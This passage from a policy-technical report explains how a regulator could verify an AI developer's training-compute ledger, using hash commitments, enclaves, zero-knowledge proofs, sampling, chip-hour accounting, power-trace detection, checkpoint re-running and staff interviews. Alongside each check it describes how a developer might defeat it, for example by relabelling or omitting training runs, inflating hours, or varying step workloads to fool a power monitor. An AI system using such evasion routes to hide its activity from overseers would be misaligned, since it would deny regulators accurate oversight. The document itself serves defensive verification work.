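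In the EU, the Commission could also fall back on a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act, which has no limit on bits. Using up its bit budget first might help, because the Commission could then argue that it had tried the less intrusive method and that the relevant rows of the ledger were now strictly necessary. A developer that expected this would probably rather grant a few more bits than hand over the rows. A regulator without the power to demand records would lack this leverage, so the size of its budget would matter much more.

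## How an answer is tied to records fixed in advance

A query can run unaltered in an enclave and leak nothing but still return a false total, because the developer can load an altered copy of its records. For example, if run B is enlarged to 4 million accelerator-hours, the developer could keep the real ledger elsewhere and load a copy that labels run B an evaluation. The query would then return 6.30 × 10^24 FLOP instead of the true total of 1.134 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold.

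*PoneglyphDB* (Gu, Fang and Nawab, 2024), which describes a database system that proves its answers, lists the "fake database" among the main threats to anyone who queries data they can't see. *VerfGraph* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a data owner may run a query on an outdated snapshot. Even if every entry in it were true, a ledger saved the day before run B started would also give 6.30 × 10^24.

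The usual defence is a commitment, in which the developer deposits a short cryptographic fingerprint of its records before it knows what the regulator will ask. The query later runs only if the loaded records match the fingerprint.

### Depositing a fingerprint

The fingerprint is a hash, produced by the same kind of calculation a chip uses to measure the software in an enclave. It is typically 32 bytes long, however large the records are. A good commitment is binding, meaning the developer can't find a different ledger with the same fingerprint, and hiding, meaning the fingerprint reveals nothing about the ledger.

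A plain hash is binding but doesn't always hide much. Suppose the developer deposited a hash of run B's row alone, and the regulator knew everything in that row except the accelerator-hours, a whole number below 10 million. An ordinary computer could hash all 10 million possible rows in seconds and find the match. The developer can prevent this by including a secret random number in each row before hashing it.

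With a large ledger it helps to arrange the hashes in a tree, known as a Merkle tree. For four rows it looks like this:

```
a = hash(row 1, secret 1)
b = hash(row 2, secret 2)
c = hash(row 3, secret 3)
d = hash(row 4, secret 4)
left    = hash(a, b)
right   = hash(c, d)
deposit = hash(left, right)
```

The developer deposits only the last line. To show that row 3 was in the ledger, it supplies row 3, its secret number, d and left, and anyone can recompute the deposit from those. For the 384 million utilisation readings in the earlier example, the tree would have 29 levels, so checking one reading would take 29 hashes, which total less than a kilobyte.

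One deposit can cover every table and every later query. Li, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *ZKSQL* that this ties a batch of related answers to the same data. A developer couldn't use one ledger to answer a query about compute and a different one to answer a query about datasets.

The records also need a fixed format. A hash changes if somebody sorts the rows differently or writes 0.35 as 0.350, so a harmless re-export of the ledger could look like tampering. A regulator would want to mandate columns and units anyway, and the same rules could fix the order of rows and the number of decimal places.

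### Checking the records inside an enclave

With a deposit in place, an enclave can run the compute query in six steps:

1. The regulator checks the enclave's attestation report. It then sends its query, its copy of the deposited fingerprint and a nonce, the random number that shows a report is fresh.
2. The developer makes its own checks and sends the ledger, the utilisation log, the chip list and the secret numbers over an encrypted connection.
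3. The enclave recomputes the fingerprint from the rows it received.
4. It compares this with the deposited fingerprint. If they differ, it stops and reports only that the records did not match.
5. If they match, it runs the query.
6. It writes the fingerprint of the code, the fingerprint of the records, the result and the nonce into one list. The chip signs a report that contains the hash of that list.

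The regulator could skip step 4 and compare the fingerprints itself after receiving the report. But by then, a query on the wrong records would have released an answer and used part of the bit budget.

Each item in the signed list blocks a different way of cheating.

| Item in the report | What the developer could do without it |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the code | Run a different program, such as one that skips run B |
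| Fingerprint of the records | Load a tidied or outdated ledger |
| Result | Run everything correctly, then pass on another number |
| Nonce | Send an old report again |

The items have to be in the same signed report. If the enclave signed one report for the records and another for the result, the developer could run the query on both the real ledger and the tidied copy, then send the regulator the records report from the first run and the result from the second, both with genuine signatures.

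A mismatch must also have consequences. A developer that expected a bad answer could load a ledger with one character changed, and the enclave would correctly block the query. If the law treated this as a technical fault, the developer could avoid the query indefinitely. The regulator should probably allow one retry and then treat a second mismatch as a refusal by the developer.

### What the Attestable Audits prototype measured

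The design closest to this for AI audits is *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025), which binds a score to a model, a set of test questions and the test code. An enclave hashes the model and the test material, runs the test and publishes the attestation to a transparency log, a public list that people can add to but not edit. When a user later talks to the model, a second enclave checks that the model's hash matches the audited one before the model answers. The report for each response includes the audit score.

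It is easy to leave something out of the signed report. According to the text of the published protocol, the attestation binds the hashes to the result, but in the pseudocode for the audit step, the chip signs only the hashes of the model and the test material, and the enclave publishes the score separately. If a system followed the pseudocode exactly, somebody could publish a different score next to a genuine attestation. This is easy to fix by signing the score too, as the protocol already does in the step that answers users.

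Schnabl and colleagues tested a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering multiple-choice questions, summarising and toxic requests.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Same 4 cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
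| Same-priced machine, 8 cores, no enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave itself slowed the processor by only about 10%. It cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor mainly because it needed a larger machine, half of which it couldn't use. By the paper's figures, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper reports this overhead as 21.7 times, but that is the ratio between an ordinary processor and a GPU.

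An audit of a model would now cost less than these figures suggest, because the prototype couldn't use a GPU. The double-blind evaluations of Gemini ran in an enclave on an H100, and Trask and colleagues cite an overhead of less than 5% for that setup. A ledger query on an ordinary processor would still cost twice as much, but that would not matter for a few minutes on one server.

Schnabl and colleagues also point out a drawback of running the same audit on enclaves from several makers so that each party can choose which report to believe. Each enclave receives the secrets, so one broken enclave is enough to leak them. A regulator that wanted both an AMD and an Intel report on the same ledger would be asking the developer to accept that risk.

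### Proving the answer without special hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer convince the regulator that an answer is correct without revealing the data behind it. The developer runs the query on its own computers, without an enclave, and sends back the result with a proof. The regulator checks the proof against the deposited fingerprint.

Li and colleagues designed ZKSQL with regulators in mind. The US Department of Education publishes figures that universities supply, such as graduation rates, and the universities must protect their students' records. In 2022 Columbia University fell several places in a national ranking after some of its figures turned out to be wrong. With ZKSQL, the department could ask a university for its graduation rate and receive a proof that the university had calculated it from its committed database.

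The method turns a calculation into a table whose rows have to obey simple equations. Ma and colleagues illustrate it with four rows of products and a running total, and the compute query fits the same layout. For the original developer, whose run B took 1.4 million hours, the table is:

| Run | Hours | Utilisation (%) | Product | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000,000 | 35 | 175,000,000 | 175,000,000 |
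| B | 1,400,000 | 35 | 49,000,000 | 224,000,000 |

Three rules make the answer correct:

- In every row, product − hours × utilisation = 0.
- The running total starts at the first product, and each later row adds its own product to the total above it.
- The last running total equals the answer that the developer claims, 224,000,000.

The regulator multiplies the answer by 3,600 seconds and by 10^13, which is 1% of the chip's peak speed, and gets 8.064 × 10^24 FLOP.

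To handle evaluation jobs, each row of the table needs a marker that is 1 if the job counts and 0 if it doesn't. The product includes the marker, and another rule ties the marker to the job's stated purpose. The developer can't drop run B from the table because the rows must match the deposit, and it can't set run B's marker to 0 while the ledger lists the run as "training".

To let the regulator check these rules without seeing the table, the developer encodes each column as a polynomial, a formula whose value at the first point is the first entry, at the second point the second entry, and so on. The rules become equations between polynomials that hold only if every row obeys them. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if any row breaks a rule, the equations fail at almost every point, and testing one random point is enough. Gu and colleagues work with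 numbers up to about 10^76. With a million rows, the chance that a false table passes is far below one in 10^60.

The developer must commit to the polynomials before anyone picks the random point, or it could build a false table that passes the check at that point. The developer then reveals the polynomials' values there, with a short proof that they come from the committed columns. Random numbers mixed into the polynomials keep those values from revealing anything about the real entries.

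The proof must also show that no rows are missing from intermediate steps. ZKSQL does this partly by checking results instead of retracing every operation. To prove that it has sorted a table, for example, the developer shows that the output has the same rows as the input and that adjacent rows are in the right order. In Li and colleagues' tests, this made queries that rely on sorting and joining tables at least 100 times faster to prove.

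A proof doesn't reduce what the answer reveals. Gu and colleagues give the example of a query for every row in a table, which their system would answer with a valid proof. The checks on results and the bit budget would still apply.

### What proofs cost

The computation needed to prove that a database query was answered correctly has fallen quickly. Researchers usually test their systems on TPC-H, a standard set of 22 business queries on invented sales data.

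| System | Rows in main table | Time to prove a query | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoneglyphDB (2024) | 60,000 | 161 to 313 seconds | Under 1 second | 9 to 30 kB |
| TruthTable (2026) | 1 million (whole database) | 55 seconds on average | 32 milliseconds | 24 kB |

ZKSQL's proofs also took minutes at 60,000 rows. Li and colleagues found this several orders of magnitude slower than running the queries without proofs, and thought it would probably be too slow for very large datasets. They considered it practical where the stakes are high, as they are in an investigation. The PoneglyphDB figures are for three of the benchmark's queries. Committing to its database took only 2.89 seconds, and the developer has to do this once rather than for every query.

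For the newer system, *TruthTable* (Namboothiry, Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) reports proving times 6 to 63 times better than earlier work. The system supports 17 of the 22 queries.

A ledger of a few hundred jobs is tiny by these standards, but the utilisation log is difficult because it has 384 million readings. In PoneglyphDB's tests, one query took 180 seconds at 60,000 rows and 683 seconds at 240,000, so time grew roughly in proportion to the data. If TruthTable's proving time grew the same way, a proof over the whole log would take nearly six hours. Using one average per accelerator-hour would cut the log to 6.4 million rows and the proof to about six minutes. These estimates are rough because the benchmark queries are more complicated than a sum, and memory might be a tighter limit than time.

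Proofs about models are much further from being usable. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a developer commit to its training data and its model's weights, and prove that training on the data produced the weights. An outsider can then ask for any calculation on either of them and receive a proof with the answer. The training proof would show whether the committed dataset is the one the model was trained on, which a ledger query can't show.

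Their audits cost between $0.42, for a rough check on whether a film recommender was suppressing a title, and $8,456, for a check that involved training the recommender twice. A copyright check on 1,020 flower photographs cost $108, or about 10 cents each. At that price, checking 10 billion training documents would cost about $1 billion. Checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds, but proving a single training step on one image took up to 328 seconds, even though the models were small image classifiers and recommenders. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still describes zero-knowledge proofs as computationally prohibitive for language models with tens of billions of parameters.

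### Choosing between an enclave and a proof

| | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator has to trust | The chip maker, and that nobody has physically attacked the machine | The mathematics and the proof software |
| Cost | Close to an ordinary run | Minutes to hours for a database query |
| Queries | Almost any program | Supported database queries, or calculations on very small models |
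| Hiding the query from the developer | Partly possible | Not possible, because the developer has to prove it |

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), a paper on auditing AI software, makes a similar division. It recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits in which the parties want to trust only cryptography and keep evidence that others can recheck. It recommends enclaves where the parties accept trusting hardware.

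If the result has to support a fine, it matters whether others can recheck it. Most of the newer systems produce a proof that anyone can verify later, including a court or a second regulator. ZKSQL instead uses a series of challenges and responses, and Gu and colleagues note that these can convince only the verifier who took part. An enclave's report can also be rechecked, but a defence lawyer could point to published attacks on that type of chip.

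The software behind a proof can have bugs too. *qedb* (Botta, Bottoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof system built specifically for databases, without general-purpose proof tools. The paper reports that the system needs less than a tenth as much code as systems built on such tools, which would make a security review easier. The size of the system's proofs doesn't depend on the size of the database.

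Proofs are also starting to cover questions about how records are connected. Ma and colleagues' system handles graphs, which are networks of linked items, and produces proofs 34 to 60 times faster than its predecessor on complex queries. In their example, an auditor asks how many buyers are reachable from a suspicious seller. An AI regulator could ask for the compute used by every job that a model's checkpoints link back to, regardless of what the developer named those jobs.

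For the compute question, an enclave is probably the sensible default, with a proof used only if the developer disputes a figure. But proof systems need a deposit that commits to columns encoded as polynomials, while an enclave can work from a simple tree of hashes. A regulator that wanted the option of a proof would have to require the polynomial deposit from the beginning, or have the developer make both.

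### When the developer has to commit

A commitment protects only against changes made after it is deposited, so the developer can rewrite the record of an event until then. The developer should therefore commit to records as it creates them.

Suppose the developer runs the enlarged run B on 10,000 accelerators. The run takes 400 hours (nearly 17 days), and the total for both runs passes 10^25 FLOP on day 13. If the developer deposits a fingerprint every night, twelve days of entries that call run B "training" are already fixed by then. If it deposits one only once a quarter, it can finish the run, notice that the total has passed 10^25 FLOP, and relabel the entries before the next deposit.

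Chips could eventually shorten the gap further. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses accelerators that would themselves produce verifiable reports of the compute and data used in training. It treats tampering by well-resourced attackers and the long lead time for new hardware as open problems.

The developer also has to make the same deposit to everyone. *Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao and colleagues, 2022), on proving that a company has removed someone's data from a model, describes a dishonest company that deletes the data from one version of the model, shows the customer that version, and goes on using the other. A developer could similarly deposit its real ledger with one regulator and a tidied ledger with another, or deposit several versions and later pick the most convenient. A public log with a single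 series of entries for each developer would prevent this. Gu and colleagues suggest a blockchain, but a log that several regulators copy and compare would also work.

### Correcting a record without breaking the commitment

Honest ledgers contain mistakes. If the developer fixed an entry by overwriting it, the records would no longer match the deposit. It should leave the old entry alone and add a new one that gives the correction, the date and the reason. Each night's deposit then builds on the one before:

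new deposit = hash(previous deposit, fingerprint of today's entries)

Changing an entry from March would change every deposit after it, while adding a correction in June changes nothing before June.

The query can report on the corrections as well as use them. For example, the developer might add an entry stating that half of the enlarged run B was evaluation, which would bring the total below the threshold. The correction may be true, but a regulator would want to know that the answer depends on it, especially if the developer added it after the investigation began. A yes-or-no check could report whether any correction since a given date had moved the total across the threshold, and would disclose one bit.

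Datasets raise a harder problem, because the law may require a developer to delete a person's data. With a tree of hashes, the developer can delete the document and its secret random number but keep the document's hash. The rest of the dataset still matches the deposit. Without the random number, nobody can use the hash to test guesses about the document's contents. Weng and colleagues use an enclave with updatable fingerprints to track which parts of a model learned from which data, though their design works only for models that a company trains in separate pieces.

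A commitment can't bring back lost records. If the developer deletes the utilisation log for run B, the regulator can prove that a log existed but not what was in it. The duty to deposit fingerprints must therefore come with a duty to keep the records. The penalty for losing them should be at least as high as the penalty for whatever they might have shown.

### If there is no commitment

EU law doesn't currently require a developer to deposit fingerprints of its training records, so a regulator starting an investigation today would probably find none. The regulator could still order the developer to fingerprint all its training records and send the result by a short deadline, and reveal its query only after receiving it. Fingerprinting a few gigabytes takes minutes, so a deadline of a day or two would be reasonable.

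The European Commission could try to obtain the fingerprint with a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act, although the developer might object that the fingerprint doesn't exist yet. Even if the request succeeded, it would reveal that an investigation was coming, and the developer could alter its ledger during those two days. But the developer would have to guess which entries mattered, and it would have to use the same altered ledger to answer every later query.

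A standing duty to make nightly deposits would avoid the warning. It could apply to any developer whose training runs passed, for example, a tenth of the threshold. The burden would be small because each deposit is only 32 bytes. For runs that finished before the duty began, the regulator would have to compare the late commitment with any copies or traces that other parties hold.

### False records from the first day

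If a developer mislabels run B as "evaluation" on the day the run starts, every nightly deposit will match the ledger, and the enclave will sign a total that is too low. A zero-knowledge proof of the same total would also pass verification.

A commitment fixes records whether or not they are true. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list among their method's limitations that it doesn't protect against someone manipulating the data itself. Gu and colleagues rely on an auditor whom both sides trust, who reads the raw database once to check that it is authentic and matches the public commitment. That requires someone to see the records, which the clean room was meant to avoid, and an auditor who found run B labelled as an evaluation might have no reason to doubt the label.

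## How false or missing records can be detected

A ledger can match its deposited fingerprint and still be false. The developer may have invented an entry, altered a real one, or left one out.

Suppose the invented developer also carried out run C, which took 2.0 million accelerator-hours at 35% utilisation, but left it out of the ledger. Run C performed 2.52 × 10^24 FLOP, so the true total for the model is 1.0584 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% over the EU threshold. The compute query still returns 8.064 × 10^24 FLOP, which is the correct total for runs A and B, the only runs in the ledger.

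| Type of falsehood | Example | Can a check of listed entries find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented entry | 2.0 million hours of customer service that never happened | Yes |
| Altered entry | Run B relabelled as an evaluation | Yes |
| Omission | Run C missing from the ledger | No |

A developer that leaves out a large run may also need the other two methods to explain what its chips were doing at the time. That helps the regulator, because a false entry is easier to find than a missing one.

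### Random checks

A regulator can pick listed entries at random and have someone compare each with other evidence, such as the job's output files. If 1% of the entries are false, the chance that 300 checks all land on true ones is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. The size of the ledger hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

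If only 0.1% of entries are false, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one, and the regulator needs about 3,000 to get back to 95%. The calculation also assumes that checkers recognise every false entry they examine. If they do so only half the time, 300 checks have a 78% chance of finding a false entry when 1% of entries are false.

A developer may need to falsify only one entry. Suppose the ledger lists 302 jobs and the only false entry is the enlarged run B, labelled as an evaluation. Checking 30 jobs at random would include it about 10% of the time. The regulator would do better to pick accelerator-hours at random and check the job each hour belongs to. The enlarged run B took 4 million of the 9 million hours in runs A and B, so if the other jobs are small, ten such picks would miss it only about 0.3% of the time. But if the developer had understated a run's hours and listed it at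 1,000, these picks would almost never find it, so a careful regulator would also check some jobs at random.

The developer also must not know in advance which entries the regulator will check. *SciCheck* (2026), a method for checking scientists' training runs, draws its sample using a number that is generated after the commitment and that neither side can predict or choose, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain.

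Even if the regulator checked all 302 jobs, though, it would not find run C.

### A dataset with half the users missing

An omission spoiled one of the largest attempts to give outside researchers a company's data. Social Science One, a consortium founded in 2018, works with technology companies to open their data to academics. It announced a dataset from Facebook on 13 February 2020, according to the Charles Koch Foundation's *Scholars Access to 38 million URL Social Media Dataset* (2020). King and Persily, the professors who led the consortium, said the dataset contained more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million web links that people had shared publicly on Facebook. For each link, researchers could see how many people of each type had viewed, shared or reacted to it.

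Facebook had left out the roughly half of its US users who had no detectable political leanings, though it had said that the data covered all its users. The project's safeguards were designed for other purposes. Social Science One vetted the researchers so that Facebook couldn't choose them, and Facebook added noise to the data to protect users' privacy. King and Persily had developed statistical methods to correct for the noise, but those methods couldn't correct for an omission that nobody knew about. Checking individual rows wouldn't have helped much either, because each row was a total for a link and didn't list the people counted in it.

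Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, discovered the problem in August 2021, when he found that the dataset didn't match a report on widely viewed content that Facebook had published that month, according to Engadget's *Facebook has been giving misinformation researchers incomplete data*. Facebook told the researchers on 10 September, nearly 19 months after the dataset's release. It blamed a technical error and said a correction could take weeks. By then Social Science One had shared the data with at least 110 researchers, and dozens of papers had relied on it, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*.

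Jennifer Allen and three co-authors had published an earlier clue that July. They estimated that fake news made up 10% of clicks in the Facebook dataset, while two comparisons using data from the audience research company Nielsen gave 7%. The gap had possible innocent explanations, such as differences between mobile and desktop use. When Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis on the corrected data, in an addendum to their *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, the estimate fell to 7%, matching the Nielsen comparisons.

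The error made Facebook look worse than it was, which suggests a mistake rather than a cover-up. A developer hiding a training run would choose what to leave out and avoid publishing anything that contradicted its ledger. Giglietto found a mismatch between two sets of Facebook's own figures, but a regulator can't count on that and should get its comparison figures from a source outside the company.

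### Counting the hours the chips could have worked

The most useful outside figure for training compute is the number of accelerator-hours available to the developer. Suppose the chip seller's delivery records show that the developer had 1,000 accelerators in the year it trained the model. A year has 8,760 hours, so those chips could have provided at most 8.76 million accelerator-hours. The ledger accounts for 6.4 million, which leaves 2.36 million unexplained, enough for Run C.

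The gap alone doesn't prove that the developer hid anything, because chips also break down, stand idle between jobs, serve customers and run small experiments. But it does limit how much computation the developer could have hidden on those chips. At 35% utilisation, 2.36 million hours would add at most 2.97 × 10^24 FLOP and bring the total to 1.10 × 10^25. At 60%, the top of the typical range, the total could reach 1.32 × 10^25.

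The regulator doesn't need an explanation for every missing hour. The declared total is 1.936 × 10^24 FLOP below the threshold, and a hidden run at 60% utilisation would need about 0.9 million hours to make up the difference. If the developer can prove that other work or idle time took up about 1.46 million of the missing hours, it almost certainly didn't cross the threshold on these chips. A developer that had carried out run C would have only 0.36 million of the missing hours left over, so it would have to fake evidence for another 1.1 million.

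Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call this "compute accounting" in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a report on how rival countries could check each other's compliance with rules on AI. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes compute accounting as a way for a developer to prove that it has not trained a model above some limit. The developer would have every workload in its data centres verified and show that together they add up to the centres' full capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) requires only proof that a large enough share of the chip-hours went to something other than a large training run.

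These checks depend on knowing about all the developer's chips. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate problem from checking known ones, and a developer can also rent chips. Cloud invoices help to detect rented chips. At $2 an hour, the price Baker and colleagues assume for an H100, run C would have cost $4 million, and a payment of that size should also appear in the developer's accounts. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a developer could split its work among several cloud companies so that none of them saw the full amount. The regulator would have to collect the customer's total from each company and add them up. Heim and colleagues add that a developer with its own cloud business shouldn't be able to avoid these checks by classing its training as internal use.

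### Measuring electricity

Electricity use can show whether the chips were idle during the missing hours. Suppose a busy accelerator, with its share of the cooling, draws 1 kilowatt and an idle one draws 0.3. If the chips were idle for all 2.36 million hours, the whole site would use about 7.1 gigawatt-hours in the year. With run C it would use about 8.5, or 20% more. A regulator could see that difference in the electricity company's meter readings, but couldn't distinguish run C from 2 million hours of serving customers, which would use a similar amount.

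Estimating FLOP directly from electricity use is harder. Baker and colleagues explain that a chip's energy use per operation depends on the type of calculation, the chip's speed and the temperature. Chips also sometimes repeat a calculation because that is quicker than fetching the stored result, so they use energy on operations that don't count as new work. An inspector would also have to look for hidden cables and generators that bypass the meter.

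The pattern of electricity use gives more information than the total. When thousands of chips train one model, they all calculate and then exchange results about once a second, and their power draw rises and falls with this cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that looks for the cycle in readings from a meter outside the developer's control. The length of the cycle changes as chips slow down or overheat, so the program uses a sonar method for tracking a signal whose frequency changes.

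In simulations, the program detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings when the developer didn't try to hide the training. It wrongly reported training in 1% of five-minute periods with no training. A day has 288 such periods, so a regulator that acted on every report would respond to about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues combined a day's readings, which let them set a false alarm rate of 0.1% for the whole day.

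They then tested eight ways of hiding training. Only one worked, which was to vary the amount of work in each training step by an extreme amount. At its strongest, this hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but the program still caught at least 87% of these runs over a full day. In small training experiments, the developer also needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. The extra compute might deter a developer, and it also puts a hidden run further over the threshold.

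These results come from simulated data, and Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested the program on a real data centre. Other work with a similar cycle also sets it off. A regulator would mostly use it to look for contradictions with the ledger, such as a training pattern in a week when the ledger lists only customer service. That requires a meter that was already running at the time. The program would also miss run C if the run had generated synthetic data for the model, because generating text doesn't have the same cycle, though that compute can still count towards the threshold.

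### Stretching a declared run

The developer could close the gap in its hours by overstating the hours of a real job instead of inventing one. Run A took 5.0 million hours at 35% utilisation, but the developer could record it as 7.0 million hours at 25%, which is within the typical range for utilisation. Both versions come to 6.30 × 10^24 FLOP, so the compute query would return the same total. The ledger would then account for 8.4 million of the 8.76 million hours, and the extra 2 million would hide run C. The electricity bill wouldn't expose the change because the chips really were busy, and the power pattern wouldn't expose it if run C was ordinary training.

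Baker and colleagues suggest that the checker calculate how many hours an efficient operator would have needed for the declared FLOP, rather than rely on the developer's own utilisation figures. At 60% utilisation, one accelerator-hour yields 2.16 × 10^18 FLOP, so runs A and B would need only 3.73 million hours. That leaves 5.03 million hours unexplained, which the stretched ledger would otherwise have hidden.

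But an honest developer whose chips really ran at 35% would face the same 5.03 million unexplained hours. Baker and colleagues suggest using the utilisation that similar workloads have achieved in practice and helping developers become more efficient, but they concede that large margins of error may remain. Another option is to rerun a small piece of run A and time it. If the chips reach 35%, the developer will have to explain why its ledger gives 25%.

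### Re-running part of a training job

Rerunning part of the training can also show whether the job happened as described. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) builds on an earlier idea called proof-of-learning. The developer gives the checker its training data, code and the checkpoints saved during training. The checker loads one checkpoint, trains on the data the developer says came next, and compares the result with the following checkpoint. The two never match exactly because the hardware introduces small random differences, so the checker measures the gap between them relative to how much the model changed during that part of the training.

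A developer could falsify its training history, for instance by claiming that training started from almost fully trained weights. Choi and colleagues prevent this by deriving both the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing a single bit of the data changes the order completely, so the checkpoints no longer match it.

Re-running all of the training would take as much compute as the original run, so Choi and colleagues added a test that needs less. A model fits text it has just trained on slightly better than text it has never seen, and the effect fades as training goes on. Each checkpoint should therefore fit the most recent training data best. The checker can test this on 1% of the data. Together with the check on the data order, this takes about 1.3% of the original training compute.

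Researchers tested several kinds of cheating on GPT-2, a small language model that they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. In one case, the developer secretly added other data to a single segment of the training. A test that needs little computation missed this because it can only examine data that the developer has declared. But the model's weights changed by a suspicious amount in that segment, and re-running the segment exposed the extra data, even when the addition was only 5%.

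The most relevant test for run C joined the first half of one training run to the second half of another. The join showed up as a sudden jump in the weights, and the later checkpoints showed no trace of the data from before the join. If run C was an unlisted stretch of training between runs A and B, the checkpoints would show the same kind of jump. Checking the full chain of checkpoints, from the random starting weights to the released model, can therefore reveal an omission that no query on the ledger would find. This works only for runs that changed the model's weights. If run C generated synthetic data, the chain would have no break.

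Suppose the regulator divides run A into 1,000 segments of 5,000 accelerator-hours and re-runs ten of them, chosen at random, using 1% of the run's compute. If the developer added undeclared data to a fifth of the segments, the regulator has an 89% chance of picking at least one of those. If only 1% of the segments contain undeclared data, the chance is about 10%. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments.

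A large model's checkpoints also take up a lot of storage space. *SciCheck* reduces the space needed. At the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data), the scientist commits to all of that epoch's checkpoints, and the random draw then picks which segments to check. The scientist keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the rest. Large language models are often trained on most of their data only once, so their developers would need to do this at shorter intervals, such as daily, which would fit well with nightly deposits.

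Several difficulties remain:

- The check on the data order doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts, because nobody knows the data in advance. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily.
- The checker needs hardware similar to the developer's. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could re-run a chosen segment itself and save checkpoints more often, until the pieces are small enough for the checker to handle.
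- The checker needs the actual data and weights, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes doing the work in a data centre that both sides trust. A secure enclave with accelerators might also work for small pieces.

### Records signed by the chips

Accelerators could also sign their records as they create them. In the design O'Gara and colleagues describe, each chip has a protected meter that measures its activity, for example by counting clock cycles, and signs the readings. Unless the developer had tampered with the chip, it could not invent an hour of work or lengthen run A in the records without invalidating the signatures.

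The developer could still hold back some of the signed readings, such as those for one run, and every reading the regulator received would be genuine. Numbering the readings would solve part of this problem, because a missing reading would leave a gap in the sequence. The developer could also leave out whole chips, so O'Gara and colleagues argue that the regulator needs to know which chips made up the training cluster. They discuss having chips identify one another before exchanging data, which could produce a reliable list of the cluster's chips. The list would need regular updates, because chips in large clusters often fail and have to be replaced.

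Signed readings also don't show what the work was for. If the developer falsely labelled run B as an evaluation, its signed hours would still be accurate. Software could try to classify each job from signs such as the number of chips, how steadily they worked and how they communicated. O'Gara and colleagues note that a developer could confuse such software by mixing in irrelevant calculations.

Baker and colleagues suggest monitoring existing chips with external devices that record the data passing between accelerators. These could be installed in data centres already running, but the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware. Many of the devices in their report don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them, so a regulator starting now would have to rely on invoices, meters and checkpoints.

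### Comparing separate systems

Clean rooms are well suited to comparing records from different systems, because the regulator needs to know only whether they agree. Three comparisons would help to find run C:

- Does every checkpoint in the developer's storage match a job in the ledger?
- Does every dataset that a model generated have a job that generated it?
- Do the hours that each cloud company billed match the hours that the ledger lists for that company?

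For the third question, the developer and the cloud company could each send its table to the same enclave. The enclave would return "match" or "no match", which would use only one bit of the regulator's budget.

The second question is useful because neither the power pattern nor the chain of checkpoints reveals a run that generates data. To answer it without exposing such a run, the developer would also have to falsify its dataset inventory, perhaps by marking the generated text as licensed. Each new falsehood gives the regulator another entry to check and probably involves another team of employees.

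Comparing records from two of the developer's own systems is a weaker check than comparing one of them with an outsider's records, because the developer can alter both of its own. Records will also sometimes disagree even when the developer is honest. Staff delete old checkpoints, and a cloud company may bill for a machine that crashed before its job started. The query would therefore need a tolerance, such as accepting hours that agree to within 2%. On 8.4 million hours, that would allow a gap of 168,000 hours, which is too small to hide run C but large enough to matter for a developer very close to the threshold.

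### Asking the people who were there

Run C would have kept 1,000 accelerators busy for 83 days, and many people would have known about it. Baker and colleagues estimate that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees. They list people who might know about undeclared work on a known cluster, including the engineers who did it, the managers who ordered it and the staff who run the data centre. Unlike a query, an interview can address an omission directly, for example by asking whether the cluster ran any large training job that isn't on the list.

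Baker and colleagues propose a way for employees to check the records without giving the regulator a copy. The developer puts its declarations on a computer in a supervised room, and an employee reads the parts that concern their own work. Representatives of both sides are present, but neither can see the screen. The regulator takes only a hash of the files, to confirm that these are the records it received elsewhere. If the developer had already committed to a ledger, the regulator could compare that hash with the deposit.

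An employee who reports a problem also needs protection. If only whistleblowers visited the regulator, the developer would know who they were, so Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer regularly send relevant staff to an office the regulator controls, for visits of equal length. They also consider financial rewards. In the US, by their account, tips contributed to about $2 billion or more in fines by the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2023, and whistleblowers receive 10% to 30% of the fines they help bring about. Rewards might encourage false accusations, so they suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms the report.

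A determined developer could split the work so that only a few loyal employees understood all of it. An engineer on run C might believe that another team had declared it. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblowing and interviews would work against a developer that did this. But both methods need little new technology, and even a vague tip is useful. If an employee remembers only that the cluster was busy all autumn, the regulator knows which months' invoices and meter readings to request first.
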